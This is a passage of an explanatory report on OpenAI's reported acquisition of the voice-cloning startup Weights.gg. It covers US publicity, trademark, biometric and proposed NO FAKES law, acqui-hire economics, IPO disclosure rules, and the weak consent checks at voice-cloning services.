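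The publicity claim survived because New York prohibits using a person's voice for advertising or trade without consent, and Oetken saw no reason to exempt digital clones. Lovo also argued that the actors had missed the one-year deadline for suing. Levi and colleagues report that Oetken rejected this argument because Lovo's system arguably replicated the voices again each time it generated a clip. The deadline might therefore restart many times a day for a company running a popular clone.

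One important difference is that Lovo's own people obtained the recordings and its product contained the clones, while Weights.gg mostly offered models that users had made.

Section 230, a federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what users post. It makes an exception for intellectual property claims, but courts disagree on whether that exception includes claims under a state's right of publicity. The federal appeals court that covers California decided in 2007 that the exception applies only to federal intellectual property law, while the one that covers Pennsylvania decided in 2021 that it applies to state law too. Swift would therefore have had a harder time suing Weights.gg in San Francisco, where it was based, than in Philadelphia. Section 230 also doesn't protect a site from liability for content it helped create, and a court could decide that a company helped create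 the models by training them on its servers.

Free speech is another possible defence, though it is stronger for parodies than for straightforward imitations. In 2011 a California appeals court let the band No Doubt sue the maker of the video game *Band Hero*, whose realistic avatars of the members could perform other artists' songs. The court found that the avatars added little of their own because they showed the musicians doing what made them famous. A court could find the same of most AI covers, which also imitate musicians performing.

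### Trademark and false endorsement

Trademark law protects signs that show buyers who made or approved a product, and a voice can be such a sign. In 1992 the court that decided *Midler* upheld a verdict for the singer Tom Waits after Frito-Lay used an impersonator in a radio commercial for Doritos. Listeners could easily have thought Waits endorsed the snack.

In *Lovo*, Oetken accepted that a voice could work this way, but not that the actors' voices did, because they were the product and Lovo's marketing made clear that they were AI clones. Swift would face the same problem with a model of her voice on a site full of fan uploads, since few people downloading it would think she had approved it. She would have a much better claim if somebody used the model to fake her endorsement of a product.

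Swift filed new trademark applications in April 2026. Trademarks can cover sounds, such as NBC's three chimes, so a singer can try to register a short recorded phrase. Registration makes it easier to act against people who use similar phrases to sell goods, but it does not give the owner control over everything said or sung in the same voice. The fan's model might never produce the registered phrase. An application has no such effect until the trademark office examines it and approves registration, which often takes a year or more.

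### Voiceprints in Illinois

Illinois has the strictest American law on biometric data, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. A company needs a person's written consent before it collects a fingerprint, a face scan or a "voiceprint", and it may not sell or otherwise profit from this data even with consent. People can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

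The act does not define "voiceprint". The word usually means a set of measurements that can identify a speaker, and a recording alone is generally not one. A defendant would argue that an RVC model is used to produce a voice, not to identify a speaker. Plaintiffs could answer that a file from which software can reproduce a recognisable voice must contain whatever makes that voice recognisable. Both arguments are reasonable, and the act's wording doesn't settle which is right. The suits filed in Illinois in May 2026 may let courts decide.

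The act applies only to conduct that takes place mainly in Illinois. Swift lives elsewhere, and Weights.gg was in California, so her claim would probably fail. A Chicago podcaster whose neighbour trained a model on the podcast would have had a stronger claim against the company. If 2,000 Illinois residents each recovered $1,000, the total would be $2 million, half of what investors had put into Weights.gg.

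### Bugs Bunny and Daffy Duck

Bugs Bunny is a fictional character, so he has no right of publicity or biometric privacy. Warner Bros. owns copyright in the character until the end of 2035 and has trademarks as well. The studio could object to the picture on a Bugs Bunny voice page, and to the name if it suggested an official product. Whether the studio could object to the voice is less clear. Copyright can protect a distinctive character, but a model that makes any sentence sound like Bugs copies only one of the character's traits.

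The actor who voices a character may have a claim too. In *Wendt v. Host International* (1997), two actors from the sitcom *Cheers* sued a company that had put robots resembling their characters in airport bars. The company had a licence from the studio, but the appeals court still allowed the actors' publicity claims to go to trial, because owning a character does not mean owning the actor's likeness. A voice actor could make a similar argument, though it may be weaker for a character like Bugs Bunny, because most people who recognise the voice could not name anyone who has performed it.

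### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

These older rules mostly target the person who uses an imitation. Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act (ELVIS Act), which took effect on 1 July 2024, was the first state law to also target AI voice cloning tools.

The act protects everybody's voice, including simulations of it, as long as listeners can readily identify the person. It makes two groups liable who might have escaped before:

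- people who make a voice available to the public, knowing that its owner has not authorised this
- people who make available software or another tool whose "primary purpose or function" is producing a person's voice or likeness without authorisation.

The Swift model fits the second description well, because it only imitates Swift. RVC and Replay fit it less clearly, since people can also use them on their own voices. A host like Weights.gg could fall under either rule. The act does not shield sites that remove material on request, though Section 230 might still protect them, depending on the court. Record companies can sue on behalf of artists under exclusive contract.

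### The NO FAKES bill

Congress has been considering a national version for three years. The bill introduced on 20 May 2026 is the fourth attempt, after a discussion draft in 2023 and bills in 2024 and 2025, according to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The bill would give everyone a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness.

The committee's version, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), distinguishes between replicas and the tools that make them. A digital replica is a highly realistic imitation embodied in something like a recording or video, which describes an AI cover but not a voice model. The model would count as a tool. Offering a tool to the public would be illegal if it met any one of three conditions:

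1. Its main purpose is to make unauthorised replicas of one or more "specifically identified" people.
2. It has little other commercial use.
3. Its supplier, or someone working with the supplier, promotes it for that purpose.

The Swift model meets the first condition and probably the second. A general program such as RVC meets none of them unless somebody advertises it as a way to clone Swift, and its makers would not be liable for replicas that users create with it. The bill also does not cover a fan who trains a model and keeps it private. Donaldson (2026), a lawyer at Holland & Knight, summarises the bill as covering those who "produce or distribute" replicas, but under the text, people are liable for a replica only if they make it available to the public.

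Sites that mainly host users' uploads would fall under a system like the DMCA's. After a valid notice, they would have to remove a replica or an illegal tool, and block later uploads of exact copies of the replica. As worded, the duty to block copies covers recordings but not tools, so if somebody uploaded the Swift model again after a site removed it, the site could wait for another notice before taking it down.

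Weights.gg might not have qualified for this system, because the bill excludes any site whose "primary function" is to distribute illegal cloning tools. A court would have to decide whether that described a site with thousands of celebrity models but also stock voices, image tools and chat characters. An excluded site would be liable if it knew that a model was illegal or deliberately avoided finding out, unless it removed the model as soon as it actually knew. The site could hardly claim to have learned late about a Swift model whose page showed her name and picture.

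The minimum damages depend on who the defendant is:

| Defendant | For each unauthorised recording or video | For each illegal tool |
|---|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| A hosting site that tried in good faith to comply | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| A hosting site that did not | $5,000 per copy, display or transmission, up to $750,000 | $750,000 |
| Any other company | $25,000 | $25,000 |

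A site excluded for specialising in illegal clones would apparently count as "any other company" and face lower minimum damages than a general site that ignored its duties, which may be a drafting oversight. The damages would still be ruinous for a startup. A thousand illegal models at $25,000 each come to $25 million, and courts could award more for actual losses or deliberate violations.

Bugs Bunny would not get the new right because the bill covers only human beings, living or dead. Mel Blanc, the actor who first voiced him, died in 1989. Blanc's heirs could register the right if they showed recent authorised use of his voice, and could renew it until 2059 at the latest. They would have to convince a court that listeners identify the voice as Blanc's and not just as Bugs Bunny's.

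Coincidence would be a defence only if the person imitated is not publicly known or their voice has no commercial value, so it would not have protected OpenAI in a dispute like the one over Sky. Labelling a replica as AI-generated would not be a defence.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026. On 30 September its Republican sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, tried to pass it without a formal vote, which any one senator can block. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), citing Politico, says that Cruz blocked it over concerns about free speech, including satire. Cruz had voted for the bill in committee and offered to keep working on it. Chris Coons, the leading Democratic sponsor, called it the most "ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

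The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

In *Tell Congress*, a post for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Trendacosta (2026) argues that the bill would add a layer of internet censorship instead of addressing the privacy harms of replicas. The bill exempts news, commentary, satire and parody, and sets a penalty of at least $25,000 for knowingly false notices. But a user who wants a removed parody restored must send a signature witnessed by a notary, then wait at least 14 days. Many people would give up, so Trendacosta's worry about lawful speech is justified. It applies less to the rules on tools, since a voice model does not express anything until someone uses it.

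Even if Congress passed the bill, it would not cover what Weights.gg did, because it applies only to conduct after enactment and the site closed in March. It would leave in place the ELVIS Act and other state law on digital replicas that existed on 2 January 2025.

### What the music industry did about earlier sites

In 2023 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record companies, used existing copyright law against AI Hub, the Discord community whose models later turned up on Weights.gg and other sites. It obtained a subpoena under the DMCA, which lets a copyright owner identify the person behind an account without first filing a lawsuit. It also asked Discord to shut the server down.

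The RIAA's copyright complaint was strongest against datasets, the collections of songs or isolated vocals that members shared so others could train models. Sharing them is much like any other music piracy. TorrentFreak's *Popular “AI Hub” Discord Taken Down Following Copyright Complaints* reports that it was unclear whether the RIAA was also pursuing people for sharing voice models, and that no court had yet decided whether the models themselves infringe copyright.

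The Discord server AI Hub had just over 80,000 members when the RIAA intervened. Discord left it up, and it grew to more than 500,000 members before disappearing in October 2023. The organisers of a replacement server blamed copyright for its disappearance and claimed that somebody had edited old posts to add links to protected music. TorrentFreak thought repeated copyright complaints were the likely cause but could not confirm this, or that the RIAA was responsible.

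Around a week later, the RIAA complained to the US government about Voicify, a site now called Jammable. The Office of the US Trade Representative collects nominations each year for a list of "notorious markets" abroad, and the RIAA had added a category for AI vocal cloning, with Voicify as the only site in it. According to TorrentFreak's *RIAA Reports AI Vocal Cloning Site ‘Voicify’ to the U.S. Government*, the site had over a million visits a month and charged from $7.99 a month. Its voice models included those of Taylor Swift, Donald Trump and SpongeBob.

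Here the RIAA did object to the voices. It alleged that Voicify copied songs from YouTube and turned them into AI covers. It said the copying and the covers infringed copyright, and that imitating the artists' voices infringed their right of publicity. The RIAA made these allegations in a letter to a trade office, and no judge ruled on them.

Weights.gg offered much the same service, including covers made from YouTube links. The RIAA could not have used this procedure against it, because the list is for foreign markets and Weights.gg was in San Francisco, but an American company is easier to sue in an American court than a foreign one.

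### What a buyer takes on

Whether OpenAI inherited any of this risk depends on the structure of the deal, which neither company has made public.

In a share purchase, the buyer gets the whole company, including its debts and any legal claims against it. The startup would remain liable for these as OpenAI's subsidiary, but OpenAI would not automatically be liable itself, because the law treats a company and its owner as separate. If the startup then merged into OpenAI, OpenAI would become liable.

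In an asset purchase, the buyer picks what it wants, such as code and web addresses, and the old company normally keeps its liabilities. California's Supreme Court listed the main exceptions in *Ray v. Alad* in 1977: the buyer agrees to take on the liabilities, the deal is really a merger, the buyer is merely a continuation of the seller, or the purpose is to escape debts by fraud. Hiring the whole staff is not enough on its own to make the buyer a continuation, because California courts also want to see that the seller's creditors were short-changed or that the same people owned or ran both companies. OpenAI was an established company with its own management.

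The New York Times's sources said OpenAI acquired the intellectual property and hired the staff. This is weak evidence of an asset purchase, because people often describe share purchases in the same way.

Buyers can protect themselves in either case, for example by holding back $1 million of a $10 million price for 18 months to pay any claims. The risk also shrinks with time. Counted from the closure at the end of March 2026, the usual deadline for a publicity claim is one year in New York and two in California. Copyright owners generally have three years, and people suing under the Illinois biometric act have five, so some claims could arrive as late as 2031.

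None of these protections covers a buyer's own actions. If OpenAI put the Swift model back online, it would be responsible for doing so even if it had bought only the file.

### What may happen to users' recordings

Users uploaded both other people's songs and recordings of their own voices to Weights.gg. A user who uploads a Taylor Swift song cannot give the site rights that belong to someone else, so a buyer of the site would not acquire any right to train on the song.

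The terms of service and privacy policy matter more for recordings of users' own voices. These documents often let a company pass user data to a buyer, and California's privacy law does not treat such a transfer as a sale of data. But a buyer must notify people before using the data in a materially different way. Someone who uploaded their voice to make a funny cover song probably did not expect it to help train ChatGPT.

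The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has punished companies that used personal data in ways they had not properly disclosed. In 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete users' photos and the face recognition models built from them. A company that trained a model on voice recordings without permission could likewise lose that model. If the files counted as voiceprints, the Illinois act would add another obstacle, because it requires written consent for buying voiceprints as well as for collecting them.

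Users lost access to their files on 1 April, but the company may not have deleted them. Californians have a legal right to ask large companies what personal information they hold and to have much of it deleted. A former Weights.gg user in California could therefore ask OpenAI whether it has their recordings.

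## Why OpenAI may have bought the company

OpenAI has not explained why it bought Weights.gg, a small, unprofitable startup whose catalogue was legally awkward to own. It may have wanted the engineers, the voice technology or the team's experience of running a sharing app. It may also have wanted the catalogue gone before it sold shares to the public. The record best fits a purchase made for the engineers, a common practice in Silicon Valley known as acqui-hiring.

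### How an acqui-hire works

An acqui-hire is the purchase of a company mainly to employ its staff. Coyle and Polsky (2013), in *Acqui-hiring*, gave the first formal description of these deals, based on interviews with entrepreneurs, investors, buyers and lawyers. They asked why buyers don't just hire the employees directly. California law makes it easy for employees to change jobs, so a company like OpenAI could hire six people without buying the company they work for.

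Their answer is mostly social pressure. Founders who walk out leave their investors with an empty company, and they may need those investors for their next startup. A sale gives the investors some money and lets the founders say they sold a company, which sounds better than closing one. A sale can also reduce the founders' taxes, because money paid for shares usually counts as a capital gain, while a signing bonus counts as income.

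The buyer's money goes into a compensation pool, which pays the engineers who move to the buyer, and a deal consideration pool, which pays the startup's shareholders (Sawicki, *Buying Teams*, 2015). The shareholders include the investors, the engineers themselves and sometimes early employees whom the buyer doesn't want.

Buyers may set the price by headcount, according to the National Law Review. For example, a buyer that values six engineers at $2 million each might offer $12 million, with $8 million for compensation and $4 million for the shareholders. (These figures are invented, since nobody has disclosed what OpenAI paid.) If investors had put $4 million into the startup, they could take all of the shareholders' money, because venture investors usually have a right to get their investment back before other shareholders are paid. The founders would still do well from the $8 million in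 compensation. They also help negotiate the split, which gives them a conflict of interest, because every dollar they move into compensation comes from the shareholders.

Coyle and Polsky found no established rule for the split but predicted that investors would come to expect their money back. Something similar has happened in some much larger AI deals. *The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that when Amazon hired the founders and much of the engineering team of the startup Adept in 2024, Adept's investors recovered only the $414 million they had put in.

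An acqui-hire usually ends the product, because the people who maintained it now have other work. Buyers also discard most of the startup's other assets, but they tend to keep the patents. Sawicki checked 63 acqui-hires from 2011 and 2012 against public patent records and found that the buyer nearly always acquired the patents along with the engineers. A large company can use the patents to defend itself in lawsuits. They may also discourage engineers from leaving to rebuild the same thing elsewhere. Sawicki could not tell from the data which reason mattered more.

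OpenAI had a reason to buy Weights.gg's code even if the startup had no patents. A company normally owns what its employees write. If a former Weights.gg engineer wrote something similar at OpenAI, whoever owned the old code could accuse OpenAI of copying it. Buying the code when hiring the staff removes that risk even if the code is never used again, so the purchase of the intellectual property is little evidence that OpenAI planned to use it.

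In many of the best-known AI deals, the buyer now hires the key staff and licenses the technology but leaves the company behind. The lawyer Louis Lehot describes these "license-and-hire" arrangements in an article summarised by Foley (2026). Microsoft made such a deal with the startup Inflection in 2024. According to Hutchinson, it paid about $620 million for a licence and $30 million for a waiver of legal claims over the mass hiring. Buyers like these deals partly because they avoid the antitrust review that a large purchase can trigger. That would have been no advantage with a startup as small as Weights.gg, so an ordinary purchase of its shares or assets is more likely.

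### Hiring the engineers

According to reports, Weights.gg had few other options, its product closed, and its employees moved to whatever OpenAI was working on. This is what one would expect if OpenAI mainly wanted staff.

The startup was also a typical size for an acqui-hire. According to Cooley GO, a law firm's guide for founders, most acqui-hired companies have raised less than $5 million, often with no prospect of raising more. Weights.gg had raised about $4 million and reportedly never made a profit.

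OpenAI spread the six employees across the company. Boyacıoğlu, Özdemir and Karim found that buyers break up more than 20% of acqui-hired teams. Sawicki's theory is that people who have built something together are worth more together, so splitting them up loses that extra value. But OpenAI may have valued the six as individuals. They had built a website, a desktop app and a phone app, and had kept a service running that trained models for a large audience on a small budget. Most groups at OpenAI could use someone with that experience.

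However, the outcome would look much the same if OpenAI had bought the company for another reason and then changed its mind. Apart from the anonymous sources, the only evidence of the hiring is on the website of co-founder JonLuca DeCaro, who does not explain there how the job at OpenAI came about.

OpenAI's other purchases make the staffing explanation more plausible. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI buys NextSlide as it builds an office suite inside ChatGPT*, describes most of the small ones as "recruitment exercises with a product attached" and cites the personal finance apps Hiro and Roi as examples. The table below compares Weights.gg with three other purchases that became known in 2026.

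| Company | Size of the deal | How the public learned of it | Product and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights.gg, voice cloning | price undisclosed, about six staff | unnamed sources, May | service closed, staff spread across OpenAI |
| Ona, tools for coding agents | subject to approval | news reports in June, before completion | intended for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent |
| NextSlide, presentations | price undisclosed | founder's note, August | website reduced to the note, team works on ChatGPT |
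| Glass Imaging, phone cameras | more than $300 million | unnamed sources, September | software already in Honor phones, future unclear |

NextSlide is the closest match to Weights.gg. It was about a year old when OpenAI bought it, and its product turned notes and documents into editable slides. Its founder, Ahmed Beshry, announced that the team was now helping build ChatGPT. The main differences are that Beshry made the sale public and that the team seems to have stayed together.

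The purchases of Ona and Glass Imaging look more like attempts to acquire technology. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI's latest acquisition could see big changes on the way for Codex*, reports that Ona would give Codex a suitable environment for long-running tasks. Glass Imaging's software corrects flaws in a particular camera's lens and sensor, and Riley (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly buys AI camera startup Glass Imaging for more than $300M*, connects the purchase to OpenAI's plans for consumer devices. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI buys camera startup Glass Imaging for over $300m*, reports a price more than three times the startup's valuation a year earlier. It is easy to see where OpenAI would use what it bought in both cases, but much harder to see where it would use Weights.gg.

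This comparison is rough because the list is incomplete. Small purchases become public only if someone announces or leaks them, so OpenAI may have bought other startups that nobody has written about.

### Acquiring voice technology

A company that buys a voice startup for its technology is likely to assign the staff to voice work and later release something that uses what they built. The technology is also likely to be hard to get elsewhere.

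OpenAI did not need to buy Weights.gg to get RVC, the core of the startup's voice cloning. RVC is free, and OpenAI could have downloaded it at any time since 2023. OpenAI also already had its own Voice Engine and newer speech models.

The Times's account of a scattered team and no similar product is more believable than Hoodline's view of the deal as a consolidation of talent and intellectual property. Hoodline expects OpenAI to add the startup's work to its existing voice projects, which would be a reasonable conclusion if all six employees had joined the voice team.

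Weights.gg had its own code around RVC, in Replay and in the website's training service. OpenAI may have wanted some of this code, particularly the parts that kept costs down. OpenAI's released voice products also don't offer voice conversion. If OpenAI launched a tool that changed a singer's voice while preserving the performance, it would seem much more likely that OpenAI bought the company for its technology.

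The catalogue's thousands of celebrity voice models would also have been a convenient way to test the "no-go voice list" that OpenAI proposed in 2024. This fits what the sources said about OpenAI's plans, because it would not require a new product. But there is no evidence that OpenAI did this or even received the models. It could also have made its own test clips with RVC, without taking over files that other people had made from copyrighted songs.

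### Experience with a sharing app

The Decoder compares Weights.gg to a social network, and OpenAI had a similar product in Sora, where people posted generated videos. OpenAI might well have wanted the Weights.gg team's knowledge of what people on such services like to make, how they find each other's work and how they misuse the tools.

In that case, one would expect OpenAI to keep the service running, or at least to assign the team to Sora or a similar product. Instead, OpenAI left the business. *AI plot twist* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported on 25 March 2026 that the company had decided to close Sora. The petition to save Weights.gg is dated one day earlier, so users of both services learned of the closures at around the same time.

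*OpenAI Exits Video Generation* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI wanted to move resources to more profitable work. OpenAI would end web and app access to Sora on 26 April and move the Sora team to longer-term projects such as robotics. OpenAI was making these changes in March, so it had little use for six more people who knew how to run a free sharing app.

Nobody has reported a link between the Weights.gg team and Sora, but this explanation could still be right because the date of the purchase is unknown. If OpenAI bought the company in January or February, it may have wanted the team for Sora and then reassigned everyone when it gave up on the app. That would account for the closure and for the staff ending up in different groups. However, Weights.gg had failed to turn its popularity into profit, so it was not an obvious choice to help with a consumer app that cost too much.

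### Removing the catalogue before a listing

The news site Implicator.ai has argued that the motive was more strategic, and that OpenAI wanted a catalogue of unauthorised voices out of the way as it prepared to list on the stock market.

The timing of the purchase supports this argument, even though OpenAI later delayed its listing. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI was racing to list in the fourth quarter of the year, had begun informal talks with banks and had hired finance executives to prepare. The purchase took place at some point between January and mid-May, when a listing seemed less than a year away.

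OpenAI also had reasons to worry about such a catalogue once it owned the company. A business that sells shares to the public has to describe its main risks to investors. Record labels that had not sued a startup with $4 million in funding might have taken more interest once OpenAI owned it. OpenAI would also have been embarrassed to withhold Voice Engine for fear of misuse while running a site where anyone could download a clone of Taylor Swift's voice. After the disputes over Sky and Sora, it knew how quickly a complaint from one actor could become international news.

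The catalogue disappeared, nothing similar replaced it, and OpenAI stayed quiet about the purchase, as one would expect if this was the motive. The silence is weak evidence for it, since NextSlide's founder was free to announce that company's sale and the founders of Weights.gg apparently did not announce theirs. But OpenAI was just as quiet about Glass Imaging, which made uncontroversial camera software.

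However, these reasons explain why OpenAI would close a site it already owned, not why it would buy one. Before the purchase, OpenAI wasn't responsible for the catalogue, and its investors had no reason to care about it. Buying the company increased OpenAI's exposure to the legal risk, particularly if it bought the company's shares.

Closing one site would also have done little to make celebrity voice clones harder to find. Users had been downloading the models for more than two years, many of the same voices were available elsewhere, and the software for making new ones was free. OpenAI would have had to buy or shut down many of the site's competitors to make a noticeable difference.

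The company reportedly closed because it was not profitable, which also counts against the idea that OpenAI bought it to remove the catalogue. If the founders had decided to close before OpenAI approached them, the catalogue would have disappeared within a few weeks without a purchase.

Alternatively, OpenAI may have agreed to the purchase first and made the closure a condition. Buyers often ask a seller to shut down a troublesome part of the business before they take over. If so, Implicator.ai would be right that OpenAI wanted the catalogue gone, but OpenAI would still have needed another reason to want the company, most likely its staff.

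A dated contract would show whether the agreement came before the closure notice, but not whether the founders had already decided to close when the talks began. Emails or testimony from the people involved would be better evidence. None of this is likely to become public unless somebody sues.

### OpenAI's listing plans

OpenAI was still a private company in early December 2026. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company plans to go public sometime in 2027.

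OpenAI's plan to go public has slipped over the year. On 8 June, the company disclosed in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) that it had sent a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales in the US. OpenAI had not decided when to list and thought it might take a while. The Decoder then relayed a New York Times report that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027, mainly because its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted a valuation of $1 trillion. Its last private valuation had been $730 billion.

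In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the listing would come in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). The following month Altman ruled out 2026, citing safety and calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). His explanation and the one about the valuation could both be true, though safety is the more flattering reason.

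None of these reports connects the listing to Weights.gg. The draft registration statement might mention the startup, but it is confidential. OpenAI must publish the document at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. No public filing appears to mention the purchase so far.

### When a purchase has to become public

A private company in the US can generally buy another one without telling the public, but it may have to tell the government. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must notify the antitrust authorities before completing a purchase above a certain size, then wait while the authorities decide whether to investigate. The basic threshold in 2026 is $133.9 million, and for deals not far above it, the requirement also depends on the size of the two companies. Weights.gg would have had to sell for more than 30 times what its investors had put in to reach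 that threshold.

Even a notification would not have revealed the deal, because the authorities normally keep these filings confidential. The purchase of Glass Imaging may have been large enough to require one, but the public learned of it only when unnamed people spoke to The Wall Street Journal. The secrecy around Weights.gg is therefore not suspicious in itself, since the law allows it by default and a company has little to gain from announcing that it has bought a site known for cloning celebrities' voices.

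Listed companies have stricter disclosure duties, but these depend on how important a purchase is to the buyer. The SEC's specific tests for acquisitions mostly start at 10% or 20% of the buyer's size, depending on the rule and what the company is buying. A source told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If that is close to its total assets, 10% would be about $13 billion, twice what OpenAI paid for io, the hardware startup of the designer Jony Ive. Hiring six engineers would not normally require disclosure, but a smaller deal still can if a reasonable investor would consider it important, for example because it brings a large lawsuit.

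OpenAI's registration statement may therefore never name Weights.gg, even after it becomes public. The most likely trace of the purchase is a record of shares issued to pay for it. A company that registers shares for a listing has to account for the unregistered shares it issued over the previous three years, including any it used to buy other businesses. If the owners of Weights.gg received OpenAI shares, the document should include them, though perhaps only in a total that covers several small acquisitions. If OpenAI paid cash, there will be no such entry.

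## What the closure changed for people who clone voices and people who are cloned

From 1 April 2026, nobody could search Weights.gg for a singer's voice, train a model on its servers or post a cover to its feed. People who had already downloaded a model could keep using it. The closure was therefore much harder on hobbyists who relied on the site, especially those without a good graphics card, than on people who had the files and knew how to run RVC.

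### What went offline and what did not

Suppose a fan uploaded a Taylor Swift model in 2024 and 500 people downloaded it. The closure removed the model's page, its likes and comments, and the original upload. The 500 copies still work, and anyone who has one can share it again.

The free software is still available too, and programmers still build on RVC. Hugging Face's *RVC-Realtime-GUI* (2026) describes a Windows program that converts a person's voice as they speak into a microphone. Its file names suggest a build from 29 July 2026, four months after Weights.gg closed. The program loads the two files that make up an ordinary RVC voice model. Its developer tells people to use only voices they are authorised to use, but does not mention any check.

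Other sites also host voice models. The Hugging Face page for *voiceclonnx*, another conversion tool, mentions thousands of community-trained voices on that site. This is a passing remark and not a count, but it fits the history of the AI Hub models, which were already on several sites when that community disappeared in 2023.

No public archive of the Weights.gg catalogue appears to have surfaced, and nobody seems to have counted re-uploads. This is only weak evidence that there are few re-uploads, because people who share an old model have no reason to mention where they got it.

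In a similar case, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced in May 2025 that it would ban models of real people, under pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users then organised to download the models and re-upload more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Some people had used these models to make sexual images without consent, so the re-uploads undid a safety measure. Weights.gg users had at least a week to do the same, but their petition for a backup site attracted little support, which does not suggest a comparable campaign.

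The closure probably protected obscure people more than stars. Models of Swift's voice are available from many sources, so losing one source changes little. A model of a minor streamer or somebody's classmate may have been uploaded only once and downloaded a handful of times, so it is gone if nobody kept a copy.

The closure may have made removal harder for a singer whose model survived. A lawyer could write to Weights.gg, a company in San Francisco, but someone who finds a clone of their voice in a private chat group may not know who runs the group or how many members have saved the file.

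### Where users could go next

AudioCleaner AI listed ten replacements for Weights.gg, with itself in first place. According to its own table, only four make AI covers: AudioCleaner AI, Jammable, Vocalize.fm and Covers.ai. The other six are mainly for speech, so they are little use to a fan who wants to hear Swift's voice on a Johnny Cash song. The RIAA reported Jammable to the US government in 2023, when the site was called Voicify, but it has outlasted Weights.gg.

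The table is marketing and may not be reliable. For example, it lists PlayHT as having no voice cloning, but Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, had cloned a voice with PlayHT by March 2025. Meta bought the company behind PlayHT later that year, so the service may have changed since then.

None of this fully replaces Weights.gg, which combined free training with a large user-built catalogue. AudioCleaner AI lists voice cloning as a paid feature at Jammable and Covers.ai. Its own cover tool has a ready-made library that includes BTS, BLACKPINK and Pikachu. That is enough for someone who wants a pop star's voice, but a fan of a little-known streamer would have to make the clone themselves. Nobody has published figures on how many Weights.gg users moved to any of these sites.

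### Whether commercial services check for consent

In March 2025, Consumer Reports published an assessment of six commercial voice-cloning services, summarised in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* Most did not seriously check whether the speaker had agreed, and four failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

Testers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked them to tick a box confirming that they had the legal right to clone the voice, or to make a similar declaration. Publicly accessible audio was enough to make the clone, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025).

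Descript and Resemble AI had somewhat better safeguards. Descript made users record themselves reading a statement of consent. Consumer Reports did not consider either company's check foolproof, which may explain why Gülen (2025), in *Consumer Reports: AI voice cloning tools have almost no security checks*, reports that people could bypass the safeguards of five services, not four. The fifth is most likely Descript, because IT Brew reports that users could easily get around its recorded statement.

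A company may also check some customers and not others. According to Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent*, ElevenLabs said its $99-a-month professional version required a "voice CAPTCHA", a test meant to verify the speaker. The reporters had used the $5 starter version, which a scammer would also be likely to choose.

A newer test covers only Speechify, a text-to-speech company in Miami. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared, asks the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general to act against the company. The testers cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure who had not licensed theirs. They also cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and made the clone repeat the message from the New Hampshire calls of January 2024. Speechify also voiced several known scam scripts,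 including one in which a grandchild begs for bail money.

By then Speechify was asking users to tick a box and also showing them a script to read aloud, which makes it look as if the service verifies the speaker. The testers found that the script did not prevent unauthorised cloning, so it could be worse than no check if it reassures the public.

The complaint is an advocacy document, and parts of it go too far. It argues that abusers can create accounts under false names and leave no trail to a real person. But most people who clone a voice on Speechify leave a payment record, because the free plans do not include cloning and the cheapest plan that does costs $19 a month. The complaint also alleges that users can get around some of the paywalls. Its main finding, that the testers cloned two people's voices without any real consent check, does not depend on whether abusers can stay anonymous.

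### Models that anyone can run

A commercial service can add a better check later, but the developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, cannot add one to copies that people already have.

F5-TTS, which researchers in China and Britain released in October 2024, is a popular example. This text-to-speech model was trained on about 100,000 hours of recordings and imitates a new speaker from a clip of up to about 15 seconds. Its licence forbids commercial use of the trained parameters, but no software checks whether the speaker has agreed. The same openness also has benefits, since IndicF5, the free model that clinicians used to preserve patients' voices before tongue surgery, is based on F5-TTS.

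The French company Mistral released Voxtral TTS in March 2026, within days of the Weights.gg closure. Mistral advertises that it can clone a voice from about three seconds of audio. The downloadable version apparently comes with preset voices and leaves out the component that processes a new sample, so cloning someone would normally require Mistral's service. If so, Mistral can publish the model and still control cloning, though outside developers may rebuild the missing component.

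| Tool | Audio of the imitated person | Consent check |
|---|---|---|
| RVC | ideally 10 to 50 minutes | none |
| F5-TTS | up to about 15 seconds | none |
| Voxtral TTS | about 3 seconds | no technical check announced |
| Speechify | 5 to 60 seconds | ticked box and an ineffective script prompt (2026) |
| Resemble AI | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | more than a ticked box, but not foolproof (2025) |
| ElevenLabs, basic version | one or two minutes recommended | ticked box (2025) |
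| OpenAI custom voices | at least 5 seconds of speech for GPT-Live | recorded phrase, and OpenAI approves each customer |

Most of these tools only produce speech, so they cannot replace RVC for making covers. They matter more to people who have never published a song, because some can clone a voice from a few seconds of speech.

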